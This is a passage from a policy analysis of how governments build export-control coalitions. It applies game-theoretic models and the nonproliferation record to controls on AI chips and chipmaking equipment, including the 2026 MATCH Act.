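The tool is a weakest-link item, so the level of denial is set by the least restrictive supplier, the small maker, whose restraint is 1. Even if the large rival stopped selling, the target could still get tools rated up to 9. If the small maker stops, denial rises to 3, the hub's level. Closing the hub as well raises it to 5, and if the large rival then refuses to sell, it rises to 6. Members don't need the low-end producer's cooperation if they control only tools rated above 4.

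The quantities of chips that the four candidates could supply add together, so members should first recruit the large rival, which accounts for about 70 percent of the total. The small maker accounts for less than 5 percent and can join later. The hub should be the second to join for both items.

Members may not need any of the four if the target can't use the item without a part that only one founder makes. Denial is then a best-shot good, and diplomatic effort should go into keeping that founder willing to withhold the part, perhaps by sharing the cost of its lost sales. A new member would gain a vote but wouldn't make denial more effective. The hub could still buy the part and resell it, but the founder can guard against that by attaching conditions to its sales.

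One reason to approach a low-end producer early is that it has no advanced tool to sell yet, so it would lose no sales this year by promising never to sell one. Once its firms have developed one, members may be unable to afford the compensation needed to secure the same promise. But a promise that requires no sacrifice is easy to break, so members should tie it to something the producer would lose by breaking it, such as access to their components.

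### Uniform terms, separate deals and exclusion

The order of recruitment also depends on what it takes to get each state to join. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models how founders can recruit members while giving up little. The model is of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which most states give up nuclear weapons and get access to civilian nuclear technology. The founders, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, want other states to join. Each of those states loses something by complying, and it loses more if it has a dangerous rival nearby.

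Founders can offer every state the same terms, but those terms must satisfy the state with the highest compliance costs among those they hope to attract, so the others get more than they need. Founders can instead negotiate with each state separately and offer only enough to cover its own compliance costs, but every negotiation takes time and staff. Verdier concludes that founders should offer uniform terms to states with low compliance costs and add separate deals for states with moderate costs. In this scheme, founders should leave out the states with the highest costs and punish them for staying out.

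If five states have compliance costs of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 15, a uniform offer that attracts the first four must pay each of them 6, or 24 in all. A uniform offer of 3 to each of the first three, plus a separate deal with the fourth for 6, costs 15 in all. The table adds a cost of 3 for negotiating each deal.

| How the founders recruit the first four | Paid to the states | Number of deals | Total cost |
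|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform offer to all four | 24 | 1 | 27 |
| Uniform offer to three, one separate deal | 15 | 2 | 21 |
| Uniform offer to two, two separate deals | 13 | 3 | 22 |
| Four separate deals | 12 | 4 | 24 |

The second method is the cheapest when each deal costs between 2 and 9 to negotiate. Below that range, the founders should negotiate more separate deals, and above it, they should make all four states the same offer.

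If the founders value each state's membership at 10, they will recruit the fourth state, which costs 9 including the negotiation, but not the fifth, which would cost 18. They may still punish the fifth, because the prospect of punishment makes the other states cheaper to recruit. If staying out costs a state 1, each of the first four will join for 1 less, and the payments fall from 15 to 11. The founders save 4, minus whatever they spend punishing the fifth.

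Members also have to fear being caught cheating. Suppose the fourth state gets a reward of 5, would lose 1 by staying out, and has an even chance of getting away with cheating. Complying leaves it with 5 − 6, or −1, the same as staying out. The penalty for cheating has to be 7 to make cheating no better than complying, because half of 5 minus half of 7 is also −1. If the founders double the punishment for staying out, they can cut the reward to 4, but they must raise the penalty for cheating to 8 because a member with a smaller reward has less to lose by being caught.

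The history of the NPT fits this pattern fairly well. Sweden could accept the treaty's general terms. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a plutonium-separation plant only after the United States had threatened to cut off reactor fuel and promised to keep troops there. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In data on 157 countries, Verdier found that states in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour joined at a rate 41 percent lower than other states. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent, except under the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas, whose members were slower to join. Verdier could not readily explain that exception.

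Disputes among suppliers may also slow the growth of membership. From 1977 the main nuclear exporters were divided over sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the NPT at about half the usual rate. Verdier argues that this happened because the founders could no longer punish outsiders or monitor members properly. That is plausible, but the statistical test only compares those years with the others, so anything else that changed in the same period could have produced the result.

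### When leaving a supplier out fails

In Verdier's model, each state's compliance has value whether or not other states comply. This assumption is reasonable for the NPT, since Sweden's decision not to build a bomb is worth having even if India builds one. It doesn't hold when several countries make equally good versions of a machine tool, because the target needs only one seller.

Suppose the same five states all make the tool, and denying it completely is worth 50 to the founders, or 10 for each state. The founders can recruit all five most cheaply by making a uniform offer to three and separate deals with the other two, at a total cost of 39.

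| What the founders do | Net gain if each state counts separately | Net gain if the target needs only one seller |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit four and leave out the costliest | 40 − 21 = 19 | 0 − 21 = −21 |
| Recruit all five | 50 − 39 = 11 | 50 − 39 = 11 |
| Recruit nobody | 0 | 0 |

With a weakest-link item, the founders should recruit every capable supplier or pay none of them, because leaving out only the costliest is the worst of the three choices. If the fifth state demanded 27 instead of 15, the total cost would be 51 and the founders should give up on the control. Punishing the fifth state would help only if it made the state stop selling, and a lone seller can charge the target enough to make considerable punishment tolerable.

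Excluding a producer still makes sense if its tool is too poor to matter. For AI chips, the founders can keep Verdier's method if they value each state by its capacity. A state that costs 15 to recruit and makes 40 percent of the chips costs 0.375 per percentage point, while a state that costs 1 and makes 1 percent costs 1 per point. So the state with the highest compliance cost may be the best value.

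Laboratory evidence for exclusion in weakest-link settings applies to export controls only in limited cases. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) cites experiments in which groups did much better once they could expel people who contributed little. An expelled player's choice no longer affected the group in those experiments, whereas a supplier outside a regime can still sell to the target. Members can exclude a supplier in the same sense only if they can cut it off from a part it needs to make the tool, as extraterritorial controls sometimes allow.

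### Payments that hold a weakest-link group together

Caparrós and Finus modelled a case in which every country gets the lowest level of provision that any country provides, and analysed which groups of countries would stay together to raise that minimum. If all countries would choose the same level for themselves, they need no agreement. If their preferred levels differ, no group that raises the minimum is stable without payments between its members. Well-designed payments make at least one such group stable.

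A small example shows why. Let a country's payoff be bQ − Q²/2, where Q is the common level of restraint and b is the country's concern about the target. Each country prefers Q = b. If b is 2 for one country and 6 for another, they end up at Q = 2, with payoffs of 2 and 10. Their combined payoff is highest at Q = 4, where they get 0 and 16. The move from 2 to 4 leaves the reluctant country 2 worse off and the keen one 6 better off, so any payment between 2 and 6 from the keen country to the reluctant one makes both better off than they were at Q = 2.

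With three countries, the keen ones can free-ride on each other's payments. Suppose the countries' concerns are 2, 5 and 5. Without an agreement the level is 2, and the best joint level is 4. The reluctant country again needs 2 to stay. If one keen country left, the other two countries would still agree on a level of 3.5, so it would lose only 0.625 by leaving. Each keen country will therefore pay at most 0.625 to stay, and their combined 1.25 is less than the reluctant country needs. The three-country agreement fails even though it would raise the combined payoff by 6.

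Now suppose the concerns are 3, 3 and 6. The best joint level is still 4, but the combined gain is only 1.5, because the countries would have reached a level of 3 anyway. This group is stable because the two reluctant members need only 0.5 each to stay, and the keen one would lose 2.5 by leaving, so it is better off paying them. Caparrós and Finus found more generally that the most stable mixes of members tend to gain the least from cooperating, which they call a paradox.

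Export-control regimes often resemble the unstable group, with several worried governments and one reluctant supplier. One remedy is for the whole agreement to lapse if any country leaves. A keen country that left the group with concerns of 2, 5 and 5 would then bring the level back to 2 and lose 4, so the two keen countries together would pay up to 8 to keep the reluctant one in. The lapse has to be automatic, because after a departure the remaining two would rather carry on at 3.5 than let the agreement lapse, and the country thinking of leaving knows this.

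The model leaves out competition for customers, so an actual supplier may need more than these payments. Caparrós and Finus also assume that countries will manage to choose a higher level when all of them could gain from it, but people in experiments often don't.

Caparrós and colleagues tested a voluntary agreement under those conditions. In groups of eight, each player picked a number from 1 to 7. If all eight picked 7, each earned 130. If one picked 1 instead, that player earned 70 and everyone who had picked 7 earned 10. Players could sign an agreement that took effect only if every signatory then confirmed it. It bound them to the lowest number any of them proposed. Players did form such agreements, which raised the numbers and stopped the usual drift towards low ones, but groups still fell short of the best result.

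This result is encouraging for governments that all fear the target and mainly doubt one another. It is less informative about a supplier that wants to sell, since nobody in the experiment could gain by undercutting the rest. Negotiating over the proceeds may help mixed groups. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) found that groups coordinated better when they bargained over how to share what they had produced together, which lets members discipline those who contributed little.

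### Thresholds and penalties for outsiders

A participation threshold delays an agreement's obligations until enough states have joined, which protects early members from restricting their exports alone. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) found that requiring all four players in a group to join produced at least as many agreements as requiring three, and larger total earnings. Players who joined bound themselves to contribute everything they had to a common fund. If all four joined, each ended up with 1.6 times the starting amount. If only three joined, they got 1.2 times and the player who stayed out could get 2.2 times. With a threshold of three, therefore, each player had a reason to stay out and let the others contribute.

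Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) reports that similar agreements almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. Caparrós and colleagues saw agreements in groups of eight, but their players had no reason to free-ride. This favours requiring unanimity on an export control only from the few governments that could each defeat it on their own.

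The threshold should also depend on which members the agreement needs to work. As Gerber and colleagues note, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of greenhouse-gas emissions in 1990 to take effect. An agreement on AI chips could likewise wait for suppliers with, say, 90 percent of world capacity. For a weakest-link tool, the founders should name every capable supplier and wait for all of them to join. A convention on pollution in the north-east Atlantic similarly required ratification by all the bordering states. The drawback is that the target can keep buying while the founders wait.

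Founders can also penalise states that stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied agreements whose members put tariffs on outsiders. If outsiders retaliate, a state wants to join only when the number of others that have joined exceeds

(N − 1)/2 + g ÷ 2v

where N is the number of states, g is what a state gains by not contributing, and v is the value of free trade with one partner. The first term alone is half of the other states, so an agreement of this kind needs a majority before it attracts anyone. With five states and g = 3, a state will join once three others have if v is 3, but it waits for all four others if v is 1.

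An experiment tested both cases with groups of five students. In some groups, a single player could impose the link between trade and contributions on everyone. When trade was valuable, 19 of 20 groups tried this and 15 of them coordinated very well. When trade was worth less, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. Groups that failed rarely recovered. In other groups, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. These groups were slower to start, but nearly all that tried the link succeeded, including three quarters of the groups for which trade was worth less.

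Contributions to the common fund in this experiment added up, so each new member helped. If a control works only when every supplier joins, four of five suppliers could join, put tariffs on the fifth and still deny the target nothing. The result about timing should still apply. Founders who threaten outsiders before they have enough partners risk losing trade in a dispute without getting the controls in place. They would do better to collect commitments first and start the penalties and the controls on the same day.

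Another approach is to start with a few strict members and admit others gradually. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models the choice between broad and deep cooperation. In the model, a very powerful leading state tends to form a narrow group whose members contribute a lot, while a weaker leader forms a broader group whose members contribute less. The paper also cites a 1998 argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that agreements often begin narrow and expand in stages, so that the early members can set strict rules before less committed states get a vote. Gradual expansion suits AI chips, where the early members' restraint already has some effect. For a weakest-link tool, the founders can settle the rules early but should not stop selling until the last capable supplier has joined.

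### Admissions since the 1990s

Regimes have rarely admitted members in the order the theory suggests. The table compares three membership decisions with an American rule that controlled sales to other countries without admitting them to a regime.

| Case | What the regime or its leader gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet-bloc states, 1990s | Commitments from suppliers with large arsenals and missile industries | Trade benefits granted at entry, and vetoes for governments with other aims |
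| India, from 2016 | Formal commitments from a growing supplier | A weaker link between membership and the NPT, and another veto in three regimes |
| China's failed bid for the missile regime, 2004 | No Chinese veto or access to shared intelligence | A capable supplier with no duty to consult |
| American licence rule for chips, October 2023 | A check on sales to possible transit countries | More paperwork, delays for honest buyers and some resentment |

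A single outside supplier can undermine controls on missile technology, so it made sense to recruit Russia and Ukraine, either of which could supply what the other members refused to sell. According to Beck, both wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime mainly to enter the satellite-launch market and buy Western technology. Brazil had similar reasons, and its foreign ministry called membership "a passport" to other countries' technology. Hungary and Poland developed nuclear export controls partly because they wanted full access to Western markets and closer ties with the European Union.

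These benefits attracted new members but did much less to make them refuse sales. Russia signed a nuclear agreement with Iran and had trouble controlling its missile companies. Beck also reports that Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, were willing to sell their surplus weapons to almost anyone, and that tanks and MiG-29 fighters went to Ethiopia and Eritrea. Leaving these states outside might have been worse, since they would have had the same weapons and fewer obligations. The mistake was granting new members so much at entry. Existing members could have opened their markets in stages, with each stage depending on the new member's exports in the previous year.

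India had followed the missile regime's guidelines for years before it joined in June 2016. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Because India already applied similar controls, joining probably did little at first to restrain its exports. The main gains were regular consultation and a firmer commitment from a country whose exports were likely to grow. Membership also eased some limits on sales to India. Soon after India joined the missile regime, it and Russia announced plans to extend the range of their BrahMos cruise missile well beyond 300 kilometres, a limit they had observed while India was not a member.

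The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not admitted India, mainly because China objects to a member that has not signed the NPT. In 2008 the group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that keep some facilities outside international inspection. India therefore had most of the commercial benefit of membership before it applied, so the members had little left to offer in return for further restraint. The founders of a regime should be careful about granting the benefits of membership early to a country they expect to want as a member.

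China's bid is the hardest case to judge. China could supply missile technology to countries that the members refused to supply, so on the weakest-link argument it should have been among the first candidates for membership. But Beck reported in 2000 that China had sold such technology to Iran, Pakistan and North Korea despite commitments to the United States. When China applied in 2004, members doubted that it would control its companies and did not admit it. China has kept its own list of controlled missile items, so the regime gets some of the benefit of Chinese controls without giving China a veto.

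Admitting China to the missile regime might not have stopped its sales. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them. As a member of the missile regime, it could have kept licensing exports and also blocked changes to the control list. Admitting the least restrained supplier helps only if membership changes what it sells. A trial period, in which China consulted members on sales and showed that it refused some, would have tested this before it gained a veto.

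### Transit countries

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more than 40 additional countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Officials were to presume approval for most of these destinations. The requirement was meant to let them review sales in advance and attach conditions, because buyers there might pass the chips on to China. The rule also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

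Members can deal with a transit hub by attaching conditions to the original sale, because the hub resells only what it has bought from them. They have no such leverage over a country that makes its own chips. Sale conditions also spare members from recruiting hubs one at a time, which would be slow and might not work, since a trader facing tighter customs checks in two hubs can set up a company in a third. The conditions apply whichever route the trader chooses.

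Banning sales to hubs is usually too costly. Suppose the hub in the earlier example imports 200,000 chips a year and passes 60,000 of them to the target. A ban would stop the diversion, but the members' firms would lose 140,000 legitimate sales a year. If licences with delivery checks cut the diversion to 15,000 chips, members would stop three quarters of it and keep the legitimate trade, which may be good enough for chips. For a machine tool of which the target needs only one, members should approve each sale separately and have the maker's engineers install the machine, so that the engineers can return to check that it is still there.

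Hubs also have something to gain from cooperating. Many want chips for their own data centres, and a hub's profit from reselling controlled goods is likely to be small compared with the value of a reliable supply. In Verdier's terms they are states with low compliance costs, and there are many of them, so uniform terms make more sense than dozens of separate negotiations. Members could publish one offer of faster licences for any country that passes a re-export law, shares its customs records and lets inspectors visit buyers. A country that kept leaking controlled goods would return to the slower procedure. The members' negotiators could then focus on the large rival and the small maker, whose governments will each want their own deal.

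## Applying the steps to chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2026

The governments that restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment have never published a founding agreement or a common list. Their coalition consists of separate American, Dutch and Japanese controls and extensive bargaining. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give the other supplier countries a deadline to match American rules and extend American controls to their firms if they missed it.

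### The suppliers and their sales to China

Three countries make most of the advanced machines, and firms in Germany and South Korea supply important parts and some tools of their own.

| Country | Main firms | What they make | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers | About 30 to 34 percent, financial years ending in 2025 |
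| Netherlands | ASML | Lithography machines | About a third of machine sales in 2025 |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen | Coating, etching and cleaning machines, and some lithography | About two fifths at Tokyo Electron, year to March 2025 |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Optics and lasers for ASML's machines | Mostly indirect, through ASML |
| South Korea | Hanmi, Jusung | Bonding and deposition machines | Varies widely by firm |

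In 2024 ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three American firms together sold China about $38 billion of equipment, according to a US congressional committee. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, and about 39 percent of their revenue. Most of these sales were legal, because the controls still allow a large trade in equipment for older kinds of chip.

Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government can deny them to China by itself, and it has done so. ASML and Nikon both make immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet type. These are a weakest-link item, because a control on them fails if either the Netherlands or Japan allows sales. Suppliers of etching and deposition machines include American, Japanese, Korean and Chinese firms, and the Chinese firms will not refuse Chinese customers.

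### American controls, allied controls and the 2024 exemptions

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chipmaking machines, along with almost anything American that would help a Chinese plant make advanced chips. It acted without a commitment from the other suppliers. In the two-supplier game, a government that restricts alone gets the worst payoff. Lam Research, an American equipment maker, told investors it expected to lose $2–2.5 billion of sales in 2023. Because American firms bore that cost, the restrictions were better evidence of American concern than a declaration would have been.

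The Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding with the United States in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion lithography machines on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target.

Chinese buyers therefore had 289 days after the American announcement to buy from Japan under the old rules, and 329 days to buy from the Netherlands. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling orders from previous years, so the figures don't measure how much of the rise was stockpiling. The delay still let ASML ship those orders.

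American and Dutch rules then became more alike. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over two less advanced immersion models when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government resented this, and in September 2024 it began requiring its own licences for the same models.

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking machines made abroad with American technology. It exempted 33 countries that had comparable controls or had promised them, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea. The United States published no test of whether an exempted government's controls were strict enough, and set no deadline for tightening them.

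### Where American and allied rules still differ

The remaining differences concern which machines need a licence, who may buy the rest, and who may repair them.

| | American firms | Dutch and Japanese firms | What the MATCH Act asks of allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tight limits on listed advanced machines throughout China | Licences for listed machines, with officials deciding each case | A presumption of refusal for "chokepoint" machines throughout China |
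| Customers | Almost no sales to plants making advanced chips | Few limits on unlisted machines, whoever the buyer is | A presumption of refusal for nearly everything sold to those plants |
| Servicing | A licence needed to help those plants | No equally broad rule | A licence needed for all servicing at those plants |

Suppose a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips wants an etching machine that is on no country's export-control list. Lam can't sell it one without an American licence, which it is unlikely to get, but Tokyo Electron may be free to. If it is, the American restriction shifts the order to Japan and the plant still gets its machine.

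The lithography dispute is over older machines, which matter because SMIC has used them successfully. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Dutch restrictions already cover ASML's most advanced machines and that the MATCH Act would target older ones.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. The Senate version, *To provide for export restrictions on certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2026), followed on 13 April. Its sponsors included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

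The bill uses two kinds of control. One covers chokepoint machines sold anywhere in a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The other covers nearly everything sold to particular plants that make advanced chips. Under the House committee's version of April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the process is as follows:

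1. Within 90 days of enactment, American officials identify the chokepoint machines and the plants. They must work out how to tell whether a country of concern already makes a comparable machine in high volume. They also compare American controls with those of each allied supplier.
2. Diplomats start at once to ask allied suppliers for matching controls. After 120 days they report to Congress on their progress and on any further incentives the allies would need.
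3. By day 240, the United States closes the gaps in its own rules, so that they cover every American-made chokepoint machine and every listed plant.
4. By the same day, officials either certify that all allied suppliers have adopted the controls, or others with "the same practical effect", or give Congress a list of those that have not.
5. Unless officials can certify all of them, the United States must extend its own controls to machines from the countries on that list.
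6. If one of those countries later adopts the controls, officials may lift or modify the American ones.
7. If it then weakens its controls, officials must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of determining that it has done so.

The phrase "the same practical effect" allows an ally some choice of legal form. A Dutch rule that doesn't mention China could qualify if Dutch officials refused the Chinese applications in practice. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can list a machine and then license its sale, but an ally that did this wouldn't satisfy the condition. Step 7 expressly includes weakening through the way officials handle licences.

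The 60-day limit is less strict than it looks, because the 60 days start only when American officials decide that an ally has weakened its controls, and they have no deadline for deciding. An ally could approve doubtful sales for a year while Washington gathered evidence or put off a dispute. The United States also has discretion over whether to lift its own controls if an ally complies after the deadline, which gives the ally a reason to comply early.

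For step 5, the bill can reach any foreign item that has more than zero percent controlled American content or contains chips presumably designed or made with American technology. The redesigned inspection machine in the earlier example, with 10 percent American parts, would exceed the content threshold, and the chip criterion could cover almost any modern machine. One suggested method is to remove existing licence exemptions for allied suppliers, which would end the bargain of December 2024.

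### From 150 days to 240 and back

The table compares the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026) with the April substitute and a version Baumgartner offered in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | Introduced, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April | Defence-bill amendment, 16 June |
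|---|---|---|---|
| Review of machines and plants | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest one-time waiver | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Exports to listed plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Certification to Congress | No provision for secrecy | No provision for secrecy | May be confidential |

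Under all three versions, a waiver requires officials to certify that at least one ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards controls at least as strict. They must also tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling, which is a reasonable concern given the purchases of 2023. ASML sold 279 deep ultraviolet machines in 2025, according to ABC News. At that rate it sells about 115 in 150 days and 229 in 300 days. Not all of these are immersion machines, and not all go to China, but a later deadline allows more sales to China.

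The June amendment also exempts foreign companies' existing plants in China from the countrywide controls for as long as the plants remain foreign-owned and foreign-operated. The exemption mainly helps Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips there, and so makes the bill easier for South Korea to accept.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the original bill named immersion lithography and cryogenic etching as chokepoints. An amendment then removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The article also reports that the bill would restrict five Chinese chip firms by statute.

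By July the MATCH Act was set to be added to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. On 8 December the House and Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical language on export controls. The House draft is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

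*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the December language returns to a 150-day deadline. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to allied companies' machines. Servicing at Chinese chip factories would need a licence, factories owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

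Neither chamber had voted by 9 December 2026, though a House vote was possible that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors like to attach other measures to it. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027.

The record from 2023 suggests that the 150 days allowed under the December language would be tight. Japan took 114 days from announcing its controls to applying them, and the Netherlands took 177. Both had reached an understanding with Washington before those periods began. Under the December language, they would have to negotiate and legislate within the 150 days, and the American review would take up part of that time.

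### The sponsors' case and the objections to it

The sponsors of the MATCH Act argue that China should not be able to buy from allies what it can't make and American firms can't sell. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) describes the aim as keeping adversaries from buying chokepoint equipment that they cannot build themselves. MeriTalk reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would create a level playing field for American and allied toolmakers and keep future chipmaking jobs out of China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill as a way to close gaps and coordinate with allies.

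Putting American and allied firms on an equal footing and keeping the machines from China are separate goals. If all these firms sold the same machines to China, they would compete on equal terms, but China would have the machines. Extending American controls serves both goals only where the allies are the remaining source. Another clause in the April substitute bars officials from using the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. That clause will not reassure the Europeans who have suspected since CoCom that American export controls serve American industry.

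The Dutch government opposed the bill throughout the year but cooperated with Washington in other ways. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to discuss the bill with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

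In November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "way too far". The government considers the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing agreements, and said Europe must decide its own economic future. Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington asking for changes, according to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

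Washington could address Jetten's complaint about sovereignty by leaving licensing to the Dutch, which the bill allows if Dutch controls have the same practical effect. Jetten's other complaint, that new controls are unnecessary, is a disagreement about how much China should be able to buy, and changing the legal form of the controls will not resolve it.

On 9 December an ASML executive told the Dutch parliament that the controls could erode the company's technological lead and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (2026). Revenue from China helps pay for ASML's research, and the customers it lost under a ban would go to Chinese toolmakers. FME, a Dutch industry group that includes ASML, wants a joint European response and, where possible, dialogue with China.

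The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill put €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China at risk, or 15–21 percent of its €32.7 billion of sales in 2025, but thought ASML could redirect most of that demand elsewhere. Morningstar made its estimate when the bill was new, and the softer December version may put less at risk. ASML has said that it can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028. While it is sold out, it can sell a machine refused to a Chinese customer to someone else, so the refusal costs it only the difference in price. Refusing Chinese orders would cost ASML more again if the boom in chip factories ended.

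### China's reaction and the cost of retaliation

Beijing denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July. In December a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade and technology. These statements threatened nothing specific, but China has retaliated before:

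- In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its new rules, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.
- In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States one day after the new American rule.
- In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, then suspended them the next month as part of a truce with Washington.

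That same autumn, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers were warning of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The dispute was about the company's management, not lithography, but it showed that China could respond to a Dutch decision by withholding cheap, ordinary chips that European industry needs.

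A calculation with invented figures shows why retaliation may matter more to the Dutch than lost sales. Suppose ASML loses €6 billion of Chinese orders a year, resells four fifths of the machines elsewhere, and would have made 50 percent profit on the rest. The lost profit is €0.6 billion. If the Dutch government values denial at €2 billion, and restraint costs it the same whether or not the others join in, restraint is worthwhile only if it is at least 30 percent confident that they will. If Chinese retaliation costs another €1 billion, it needs to be at least 80 percent confident. An American offer to share the cost of retaliation might therefore do more for Dutch cooperation than compensation for ASML. Officials could propose one in the reports to Congress on further incentives.

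### Whether the threat is credible

The bill makes the American threat more believable by limiting officials' discretion. The Battle Act let presidents keep excusing allies from the loss of aid, and they always did. The April substitute lets officials delay only once, for at most 60 days, before they must extend the controls to any ally that hasn't complied.

Carrying out the threat would also do fairly little harm to the United States. It would restrict only where ASML's finished machines go, so ASML could keep supplying American chip plants. ASML makes its deep ultraviolet light sources in San Diego, where American law plainly applies, and replacing them would take years. The bill requires American officials to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties for breaching them.

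In the Siberian pipeline dispute, European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules. Jetten has been much milder, promising only to do whatever it takes to "convince our American friends". ASML would probably obey American law even if he told it not to, because it has factories, staff and large customers in the United States.

Officials can still avoid carrying out the threat by certifying that weak allied controls have the same practical effect. An administration that wanted a trade deal with Beijing, or wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government, might be tempted to do so. Under the June amendment, they could certify confidentially, so neither Japan nor the public could check whether the Netherlands had been held to an easier standard. This secrecy removes much of the reassurance that a common rule should give suppliers who doubt one another. Congress could reduce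 the problem by publishing each ally's approval and refusal rates for listed machines.

The threat may also work without the allies adopting the controls. If the Dutch government lets the deadline pass, ASML still loses its Chinese sales, but the government can tell Beijing that Washington made the decision. A government that fears retaliation might prefer that to passing the law itself. But the United States would then have to police exports from a country whose own officials had no duty to help. Lithography machines are easier to track than AI chips, though, partly because they need regular service from the maker.

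### How well the bill fits a weakest-link problem

The fit is good for immersion lithography. ASML and Nikon are the only makers of the machines China wants, so denying China those machines requires both the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports. The bill calls for officials to certify every allied supplier, and if one fails, it extends American controls to that country's exports. Japan could then restrict Nikon without worrying that ASML would take the orders. In the two-supplier game, this removes the payoff from being the sole exporter, which tempts a government at φ = 4.

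The bill also defines an allied supplier by what it makes. Officials carrying out the review must consider parts such as optics, lasers and power generators as possible chokepoints. If they decide that Zeiss's optics qualify, the bill would also cover Germany, which Ford's proposed chip group left out. Controls on parts could also delay the day when China can supply itself, because its own toolmakers need foreign parts. The bill as introduced named several of these toolmakers, including AMEC, NAURA and the lithography company SMEE.

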